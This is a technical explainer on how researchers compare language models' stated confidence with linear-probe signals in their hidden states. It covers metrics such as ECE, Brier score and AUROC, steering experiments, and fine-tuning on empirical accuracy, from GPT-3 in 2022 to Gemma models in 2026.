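# Training language models to state confidence that matches their internal signals of correctness

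## Stated confidence, internal signals and how their agreement is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can say how sure they are of an answer when asked, with a reply such as "90%" or "almost certainly". This stated confidence tends to be high whether the answer is right or wrong. The numbers a model computes while producing its answer often distinguish right answers from wrong ones better. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to close this gap with further training, so that a model's stated confidence matches either what its internal numbers indicate or how often it is right.

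Whether such training works depends on which quantities are compared. A model can become better calibrated without getting better at spotting its own errors, and it can report its internal state exactly and still be wrong.

### Three quantities and how they relate

Stated confidence is the probability or hedging phrase that a model gives, in its output, for its own answer. Most papers call it verbalized or verbal confidence. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sometimes asked for an answer and a probability in one reply, and sometimes for the probability only after the model had answered. In other runs, they had the model pick a phrase from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They then turned the phrases into numbers, using either a survey of 123 people or the share of answers that were right when the model used each phrase. Stated confidence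 differs from the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which chatbot users rarely see.

The internal correctness signal is information in a model's hidden states that predicts whether its answer is right. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. Correctness is determined outside the model, usually by comparing the answer with a reference answer.

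In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The correct answer is Glasgow, but the model answered York and put its confidence at 85 out of 100. A classifier that read the model's hidden states estimated a 66.5% probability that the answer was correct.

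Two measures compare stated confidence with correctness. Calibration is how closely confidence matches frequency, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of scale. Faithfulness is agreement between stated confidence and the internal state, which can hold even if the internal state is inaccurate. How well the internal state predicts correctness is a separate property that doesn't depend on the model's wording. The internal–verbal gap is how much worse stated confidence predicts correctness than the internal signal does. For York, the internal signal was less wrong than the stated number, but it still favoured a wrong answer.

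### How a linear probe reads hidden states

Researchers usually find an internal signal with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, here to predict whether an answer is correct. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used probes on image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers because they measure a network without changing it.

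To fit theirs, Xi and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer about 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. For each answer they saved one hidden state, a list of 5,120 numbers from a chosen layer at a chosen token. A larger model compared the answer with the reference and labelled it 1 for right or 0 for wrong. (A human audit of 200 gradings found one clear error.) They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns the hidden state h into a probability:

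p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in the vector w, adds up the products and the constant b, and passes the total through the sigmoid function σ, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 50% and a total of 2 becomes 88%. The 66.5% for York corresponds to a total of about 0.69. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimize the average loss on the labelled answers, where the loss is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one.

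A probe with 5,120 weights and only about 10,000 training examples can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. Alain and Bengio warned that large networks can fit even random labels, and that a probe that did so would measure nothing. Xi and colleagues therefore penalized large weights and tested the probe on questions outside the training set.

Researchers choose the layer and token partly by trial and error. Xi and colleagues compared seven token positions and every layer, and chose layer 24 of 40 at the last token before the answer, after the model has finished its written reasoning. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two probes for each layer, one fitted on states from before the model solves the question and one on states from after. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, pooled hidden states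 over the whole prompt and reasoning because, in their view, no single position keeps all the information. More complex classifiers seem to add little. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), small neural networks did no better than linear probes.

An accurate probe shows that the model's internal states contain information about correctness and that a weighted sum can extract it. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, since the weights were fitted using answers already labelled right or wrong. It also doesn't show that the information is about the particular answer rather than the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore separates two tests. The first compares answers across questions, where a probe can succeed by recognising hard questions. The second compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so recognising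 difficulty doesn't help.

A probe that predicts a model's correctness may also not have found privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about the model's own correctness that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs would lack. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden state as having a public part, such as the topic of the question, which any model could work out, and a private part, such as whether this model managed to recall the fact. It tests for the private part by training a second probe on another model's hidden states for the same questions to predict the first model's errors. If the second probe does as well as the first, the signal was probably public. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a related test for models trained to predict their own behaviour, in which a different model is trained on identical data about the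 first to see whether the first still has an advantage.

### Scoring ten answers

For example, a model might give ten answers, five right and five wrong, and state 95% confidence in each. A probe on the model's hidden states might assign an 80% probability of being correct to five of the answers, four of which are right, and 20% to the other five, one of which is right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, and lower is better. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (often ten bins of equal width), takes the distance between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

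ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The model's answers all fall in one bin, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.5, so its ECE is 0.45. The probe's answers fall in two bins, and confidence equals accuracy in both, so its ECE is 0.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is again better. The model's squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 on each right answer and 0.95² = 0.9025 on each wrong one, which averages to 0.4525. The probe's squared error is 0.04 on each of the eight answers it places on the correct side and 0.64 on each of the other two, which averages to 0.16.

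AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The model gives all ten answers the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. The probe ranks 16 pairs correctly, ties on eight and ranks one backwards, so its AUROC is (16 + 8 × 0.5) / 25 = 0.8.

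| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 95% for all | 0.45 | 0.4525 | 0.5 |
| Model, rescaled: 50% for all | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Probe: 80% for five, 20% for five | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Probe, distorted: 99% for five, 60% for five | 0.295 | 0.258 | 0.8 |

The rescaled model has perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad. Tian and colleagues raised this objection to ECE and reported other metrics alongside it. The distorted probe's numbers are much too high, but it still ranks the answers in the same order as before, so anyone with a set of graded answers could correct the scale.

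Rescaling can fix calibration in this way because calibration depends on the confidence values themselves. AUROC depends only on their order, so, as Sarfati and colleagues note, no rescaling that preserves the order can change it. Xi and colleagues found the same effect in the confidence that Qwen3-14B stated on TriviaQA. They applied isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing map from old confidence to new, and ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013 while AUROC stayed at 0.825.

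The Brier score mixes the two properties, and one can take it apart:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration error averaged over bins, resolution is the variance of the bins' accuracy around the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers (0.25 when half are right). The Brier score is 0.2025 − 0 + 0.25 for the model and 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 for the probe. Rescaling the model's confidence can remove its reliability term of 0.2025 but can't add the probe's 0.09 of resolution, because that requires information about which answers are right.

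The difference matters when someone acts on the confidence. Suppose a user discards every answer below 50%. With the probe's scores, the share of wrong answers falls from five in ten to one in five, and one right answer is lost. With the model's stated 95%, no threshold helps. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) quantifies this with simulated data in which calibration was nearly perfect and a quarter of the answers were wrong. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85.

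ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and small samples inflate it because chance alone pushes the accuracy in a bin away from the confidence. Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 TriviaQA answers, but across ten samples of 500 from the same pool, its ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods therefore mean little on a small test set. All three metrics also skip answers for which the model gives no usable number. Qwen3-14B gave none for 28% of its answers on NQ-open, a set of questions from search-engine users. Even so, the internal–verbal gap is often too large for these effects to explain. Across four question sets and two model families, Xi and colleagues found that the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence.

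### Faithful and wrong

For faithfulness the yardstick is the model itself. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave the definition that most later work follows. For an answer that makes a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim based on its wording alone. To measure internal confidence, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the original. They add that one could use internal representations instead. If we use a probe score for the ten answers, the model's stated 95% differs from the probe by 0.15 on five answers and by 0.75 on the other five, so its average faithfulness is 0.55. A model that stated the probe's numbers would score a perfect 1, even though it would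 give 80% to one wrong answer and 20% to one right one.

A model can be badly wrong and still be faithful. Yona and her co-authors imagined a model that has thoroughly absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy material in its training data. If it states the falsehood with full confidence, it reports its internal state accurately. To be calibrated, it would have to hedge, which would misrepresent that state. Their 2026 paper calls such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct, though whether trained confidence reports should be called honest at all is disputed.

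A plain average of faithfulness scores depends on how confident the model is, so a model that is nearly always confident scores well by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore also average over confidence levels, giving each level equal weight, and on this version a model that never hedges gets 0.5. By the same formula, a model that hedged every answer at 50% would score 0.75, although its wording would convey nothing about its confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) therefore overstates the metric when it describes 0.5 as the score for wording completely unrelated to confidence. Papers also differ in what they mean by "faithfulness". In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), it is how well expressed confidence fits the truth on a single question, regardless of the model's internal state.

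### Fine-tuning and its targets

Most of the experiments change the confidence a model states through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to reproduce example outputs. Each example consists of a question, an answer and a confidence, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token given the tokens before it. This objective treats numbers as text, so if the confidence in the example is 70, then 69 is as wrong as 10. The model learns the scale only by seeing many examples.

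Many experiments adjust only a small part of the model. LoRA fine-tuning does this by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A with an inner dimension of 8 have 65,536 in total. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

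Researchers test a trained model in-domain, on questions from the dataset used in training, and out-of-domain, on questions from other datasets. The out-of-domain test is harder because a model can learn what level of confidence suits trivia questions without learning anything about its own knowledge.

The methods differ mostly in where the confidence in the examples comes from. Some researchers run a probe over the model's hidden states and write the probe score into the example. Others use empirical accuracy, the share of the model's sampled answers to a question, or to a type of question, that are correct. Still others use answer consistency, the degree to which the sampled answers to one question agree with each other, right or wrong. This method needs no answer key.

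These targets can differ greatly on a single question. Suppose a model is asked 20 times about the European City of Culture and answers York 16 times and Glasgow, the correct answer, four times. Its empirical accuracy on the question is 20%, but the consistency of its usual answer, York, is 80%.

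## What a model's stated confidence reflects before calibration training

Before calibration training, a model's stated confidence can be too high overall, or it can rank answers poorly by how likely they are to be correct. Rescaling can fix only the first problem. Experiments find both problems, in proportions that depend on the model and the type of question.

### The size of the gap

Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained further to forecast news events. On 3,020 forecasts, the model's stated confidence separated right from wrong forecasts about as well as their probe did (AUROC 0.758 against 0.756), but it was less well calibrated (ECE 0.093 against 0.044). The model was overconfident only in the upper half of the scale. Forecasts that it put at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% were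 right 44% of the time. Rescaling stated confidence to fit past forecasts could probably close most of the calibration gap without a probe. On a separate set of Al Jazeera questions, however, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587, and the probe's ECE rose to 0.140.

Two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, did worse on the same kind of question. GLM-4.5-Air's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.255 and an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.102 and 0.783 for a probe. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE was 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.054 for the probe. The probe also ranked GLM-4.7-Flash's answers better, but this advantage was no longer statistically clear after the researchers removed samples whose written reasoning had already revealed the answer.

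*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* extends the comparison to nine datasets and five open-weight models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model rated its chances of answering correctly before it answered, and rated its answer afterwards. The table shows how much the best probe improved on stated confidence at each stage, averaged over the models.

| Type of question | ECE, before answering | AUROC, before answering | ECE, after answering | AUROC, after answering |
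|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.17 | +0.10 |
| Logic | −0.20 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.15 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |

Calibration errors were largest in mathematics, even though the differences there were small. The probes also performed poorly there, with an average AUROC of 0.668 even after the model had answered, compared with 0.756 for factual recall. A training method that copies probe scores can help less when the probes are less accurate.

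The paper mainly proposes fitting a regression that takes the model's hidden state before it answers and predicts the score a probe would give after it has answered. On factual questions, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary probe on the early states and 0.756 for the later probe. Fitting the regression took few examples, though the probe that supplied its targets had used the full set of graded answers. The regression transferred to new datasets of the same type, but much less well between types, such as from factual questions to mathematics. Because it is separate from the model, it doesn't change the model's own reports.

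### Confidence and the decision to commit

Stated confidence may rank answers badly because it reflects something other than the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested this with a design adapted from experiments in which a rodent makes a choice, then either waits for its reward or gives up and starts again.

A model first answers a question. In a separate call, it receives the question and its answer and rates its confidence, either with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or with a whole number from 0 to 100. In another call, it receives the question and answer without the rating, and chooses whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The confidence prompt doesn't mention this later choice.

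Kumaran compared the ratings with calibrated token probabilities. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model's confidence in an option can be read from the probability it assigns to that option's token. The raw probabilities are far too extreme, so Kumaran divided the log-probabilities ℓ by a constant T before converting them back into probabilities with softmax(ℓ / T). Kumaran chose the T that minimized ECE on a separate set of questions.

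For each measure of confidence, the decision–truth gap compares how well it predicts the two outcomes:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model committed to had higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withheld. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, answered short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset, each with four options. Its confidence phrases predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.796 but correctness with only 0.533, a gap of 0.26. Its token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. All four models answered without writing out any reasoning, and their results were as follows.

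| Dataset | Model | Phrases | Numbers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
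| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The median gap was 0.13 for phrases and 0.02 for token probabilities, though token probabilities also had sizeable gaps in two of the eight rows. Gemma 4's numbers on MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions with ten options, provide little evidence either way because more than 98% of them were 100.

The wording of the abstention prompt could have affected the results, since it warned the model that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. When Kumaran repeated the test without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps remained, with a median of 0.16 for phrases.

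### A noisy estimate with a threshold

A decision–truth gap doesn't by itself show that stated confidence reflects anything besides evidence of correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is a poor estimate of its chance of being right, based only on evidence of correctness, and the model abstains whenever the estimate is below 60%. Its confidence then perfectly separates the answers it withholds from those it gives, with an AUROC of 1. If its AUROC for correctness is only 0.6, the threshold alone produces a gap of 0.4.

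Kumaran therefore compares two accounts of stated confidence. In the first, it is evidence of correctness plus noise. In the second, the evidence is combined with a separate component that affects the decision to commit but is unrelated to correctness. Kumaran used token probabilities as a stand-in for the evidence, fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from them, and kept the part the line didn't explain. If this remainder is only noise in the rating, it should predict neither abstention nor correctness. If it contains a decision component, it should predict abstention but not correctness.

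The results fit the second account. The remainder for the phrases predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49. The effect varied a lot. On SimpleQA, the remainder's AUROC for abstention was 0.77 in Gemma 4 but only 0.54 in GPT-4o. When Kumaran reversed the analysis and removed from the token probabilities whatever the phrases could explain, what was left still predicted correctness (AUROC 0.69) and abstention (0.63).

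This test rules out noise that affects only the rating, since that would leave a remainder that predicts nothing. It doesn't rule out noise in an internal estimate that feeds both the rating and the decision. That noise would leave a remainder that predicts abstention but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. A model might overestimate an answer's chance of being right because the name in it is familiar, then both rate it highly and commit to it. Kumaran points out that the remainder was sometimes worse than chance at picking out right answers (0.41 for Gemma 4 on SimpleQA), so it can't be leftover evidence of correctness, but it could still be a persistent misjudgement of correctness. The analysis does show that stated confidence shares something with the later decision that is unrelated to being right. It is harder to settle whether to call this readiness to commit or a mistaken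 belief, and Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence.

The gap also appears in models that reason at length before answering. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and the reasoning mode of Qwen 3 235B on four datasets, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered in their own words. The gap for confidence phrases was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 0.16. Token probabilities are a less reliable measure of correctness here, because a model that has finished reasoning is nearly certain of the next token even if it was uncertain earlier. Kumaran could compute them for seven combinations, and in four of those they ranked right answers above wrong ones less well than stated confidence did. This weakens the attempt to subtract the evidence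 of correctness for these models.

### When the model computes its confidence

If a rating and a later decision share a common source, that source should exist before the model receives either request. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for it, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. A model could work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it could compute something like confidence as it processes the answer, store it in a hidden state and retrieve it later. The researchers could test this because the hidden state at each token in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. Their prompt had a line break between the answer and the request for a rating, so anything resembling confidence at the line break must have arisen without the request.

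The first method was activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a hidden state while the model runs. The vector here was the difference between typical states for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding it at the line break raised the confidence rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

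Steering could add a signal where the model doesn't normally keep one, so the researchers also ran tests with the model's existing states. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which sent the rating to the lowest class, and then restored only the original state at the line break. The rating partly recovered. They also copied line-break states from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer more than a state from another high-confidence answer did, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same.

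Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention links, which carry information from one token to another. With a short prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the colon changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the links from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10%, no more than a control. With a longer prompt, blocking the link from the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the more than one hundred tokens in between. They conclude that storage and retrieval is the main route but not necessarily the only one. They found much the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

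The stored state contains more information than the token probabilities. The hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities explained 10%. The paper calls this a richer evaluation of the answer, but stated confidence predicted correctness less accurately than token probabilities did on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

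Kumaran later returned to this position in Gemma 4, reading the hidden state just after the answer and before the model received the abstention prompt. A linear probe there predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached about 0.66, roughly the same as combining the phrases, numbers and token probabilities. Training Gemma 4 to state the correctness probe's scores would therefore improve on the 0.533 of its phrases, but its stated confidence would still only weakly predict which answers are right. The abstention signal was nearly binary. Its values fell into two clusters, and the smaller held 15.7% of the answers, close to the model's abstention rate of 15.3%. At the end of the question, before the options and answer, the abstention probe reached only 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53.

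Kumaran then used steering to test whether the part of the state specific to stated confidence affects the model's decision whether to abstain. Kumaran subtracted the average state of the 100 answers with the lowest stated confidence from that of the 100 with the highest, and built a second vector in the same way from token probabilities. The two vectors overlapped, so Kumaran removed the component of the first that lay along the second. Adding the remainder to the model's state at the end of the abstention prompt shifted its choices on 200 other questions. Steering towards low confidence made it abstain more often, and steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstains anyway. The part specific to token probabilities also changed abstention, so the model appears to use both signals. The test doesn't show that the rating itself causes the decision,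 and Kumaran doesn't claim that it does.

### Steering the report towards the probe

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation of why a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect its internal information about correctness. They studied 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They sampled 50 answers to each question to measure the model's accuracy, and fitted a probe to predict this accuracy from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked only for the answer. They fitted a second probe to predict stated confidence from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asked the model, without solving the problem, to rate its chances of getting it right.

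In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions. Their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). This is about what one would expect from unrelated quantities, since random vectors with thousands of entries are also nearly perpendicular. Because comparing only two vectors can miss structure that the signals share, Miao and Ungar repeated the comparison with ten directions for each signal. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its explanatory power.

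Miao and Ungar got a less clear-cut result when they found the directions a different way, by subtracting the average hidden state for low values from the average for high values. The confidence and accuracy directions had a similarity of up to +0.26 under the rating-only prompt, but as low as −0.63 under a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem inflates confidence. But their joint prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal. The instruction to solve the problem might have. In Sarfati and colleagues' larger forecasting model, stated confidence was nearly the same whether or not the model reasoned first.

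If a model's internal state contains information about whether its answer is correct that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, one can read that information with a probe and use a steering vector to shift the stated confidence to match, without changing the model's weights. Miao and Ungar built their steering vector by asking each question with 11 different framings, ranging from a note telling the model that it was extremely uncertain of its abilities to no note. For each question, they subtracted the model's average internal state for confidence ratings below 25% from its average for ratings above 75%, then averaged these differences over questions.

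They next measured how stated confidence changed with the strength of the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, mean stated confidence was 45% without steering, 29% at a strength of −0.5 and 71% at +0.5. The method uses this relationship to choose a strength for each problem. If the probe predicts that the model will solve a problem 29% of the time, the method applies a strength of about −0.5 while the model states its confidence. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, because steering lowered its accuracy when it did both in the same run.

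On MATH, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These figures compare the average of 50 steered ratings with the average of 50 attempts at each problem. They measure how well the method estimates a problem's difficulty for the model, but don't test whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same problem. The method still requires graded answers for the probe and access to the model's hidden states. The probe's prediction sets the steering strength, so the final number mostly repeats that prediction, and a user could get the same information by reading the probe directly. Fine-tuning would be more useful if it let the model produce such a number without a probe.

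### Which internal signal a report should match

The internal confidence that a faithful report should express could be estimated from a probe for correctness, token probabilities or agreement among sampled answers. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared three estimates, all made on the same written reasoning, with how decisive the wording of each step sounded. The first estimate used token probabilities. The second used hidden states to weight token probabilities and carried uncertainty forward from earlier steps. For the third, the model continued the reasoning ten times from the same point, and a judge model counted how many continuations agreed with the original step.

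The estimates ranked the two models differently for faithfulness. The smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B scored higher than QwQ-32B on the hidden-state estimate (0.771 against 0.734) and on the token-probability estimate, but slightly lower on the sampling estimate (0.660 against 0.674). Some of this difference reflects arbitrary choices of scale, since the researchers converted the token-based measure to a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by 8 and capping the result. Rank correlations depend much less on such choices, and they differed even more. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate and 0.10 with the sampling estimate. None of the three estimates used a probe trained to predict correctness, so the comparison leaves out the target that several fine-tuning experiments use.

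Another problem with answer consistency is that it depends on the sampling settings. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of Eternis-Forecaster 8B's answers that agreed with its most common one fell from 66% to 30%. Its accuracy stayed near 37% and its stated confidence near 50%. Stated confidence that matched consistency would have had to fall by more than half, even though the model was right about as often.

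Users deciding whether to trust an answer need the signal that best predicts correctness, which can differ by model, while predicting what the model will do with its answer requires the signal behind its decisions. In Gemma 4, the probe directions for correctness and abstention had a cosine similarity of −0.01, and stated confidence already predicted abstention far better than it predicted correctness. Training stated confidence to follow the correctness probe could make it more useful to users but less informative about how the model will act.

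## Training on empirical accuracy: GPT-3 in 2022 and Gemma 3 in 2026

Training a model to state its empirical accuracy requires an answer key but no access to its hidden states. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced this method in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), using GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. They say no one had previously shown that a language model could state calibrated confidence in its own answers.

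### One label for each type of question

Lin and colleagues wrote CalibratedMath, a test suite of 21 arithmetic tasks that range from addition and rounding to naming a prime number below some limit. They split the tasks into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format (1000 or 1,000). Arithmetic suited the experiment because some sub-tasks were predictably harder for GPT-3 than others. The model's strengths also differed from people's, so it couldn't do well by copying the confidence people express in its training text.

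For each sub-task T, they had GPT-3 answer 100 random questions and calculated the share it got right:

p̂_T = correct answers in T / 100

Every question in the sub-task then received this percentage as its confidence label. In one example, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the label is 19% because it got most roundings of that kind wrong. The model learned to produce the label from the question followed by its own answer, right or wrong. Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's original answers throughout and tested only its confidence in them, so the training couldn't affect accuracy.

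The labels don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a sub-task. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a sub-task right. Both are labeled 50%, so a model that correctly gave them 100% and 0% would be penalized for not matching the labels. Lin and colleagues therefore stopped training after about 2,700 of their roughly 10,000 examples. After that point, the model kept getting closer to the labels, but its squared error on individual training answers stopped falling.

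### Results on new kinds of arithmetic

The training questions, called Add-subtract, covered addition, subtraction, rounding and number sequences. One test set, Multi-answer, had questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy across sub-tasks was 65% on this set, compared with 21% on the training questions, so a model that had only learned how confident to be about addition would state confidence that was far too low. The other test set, Multiply-divide, was slightly harder than the training questions.

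Lin and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage and another to choose from five confidence categories. They compared both with the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its answer without this training, and with a version trained to judge its answers true or false, using the probability of "True" as its confidence. They also compared them with a baseline that always gave the same confidence, set to the value that scored best on the training questions. The calibration error in the table is calculated like ECE, but each bin holds the same number of answers.

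| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Stated category | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Answer probability, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Trained true/false judgement | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
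| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated percentages did best by a wide margin on Multi-answer, though they were still too low. On Multiply-divide, they did no better than the constant, and the untrained model's answer probabilities did better than both trained versions.

GPT-3's accuracy can be worked out from the constant's scores. For a constant c and an accuracy a, the calibration error is |a − c| and the Brier score is a(1 − a) + (a − c)². The figures in the table imply that c was about 0.26 and that GPT-3's accuracy was about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. A stricter baseline is a constant set to the true accuracy of each test set, which nobody would know in advance. It would have had Brier scores of 0.244 and 0.146. GPT-3's stated percentages scored 0.220 and 0.155, slightly better than this baseline on Multi-answer and slightly worse on Multiply-divide.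 The percentages contained information about which answers were right, but poor calibration on unfamiliar tasks cancelled much of its value.

The training labels also limited which percentages the model could learn to state. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Multiply-divide as the training set, where GPT-3 was so inaccurate that labels above 50% were rare. The calibration error of its stated percentages on Multi-answer rose to 0.407, about the same as the 0.395 from stating one constant percentage for every question. The researchers suspect the trained model produces a number such as 96% only if it has seen that exact number in training.

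### Simple features or existing representations

GPT-3 could have learned a shortcut, such as giving low confidence to questions with large numbers. To test this, Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the same labels using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier score was 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide, compared with 0.290 and 0.127 for the version of GPT-3 that stated categories. They concluded that these features can't fully explain the results. The difference on Multi-answer is tiny, although the version that stated percentages did much better there. The regression was also at a disadvantage on that set, since it couldn't have learned a weight for operations missing from its training data, such as naming a prime. The test also doesn't rule out that GPT-3 relied on richer features of the question.

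They also considered whether GPT-3 had simply learned to put the token probabilities of its answers into words. The trained model's stated percentages generalized to Multi-answer much better than its answer probabilities did. On Multiply-divide, the performance of the two measures was only moderately correlated across sub-tasks. GPT-3 must therefore have used some information besides its answer probabilities.

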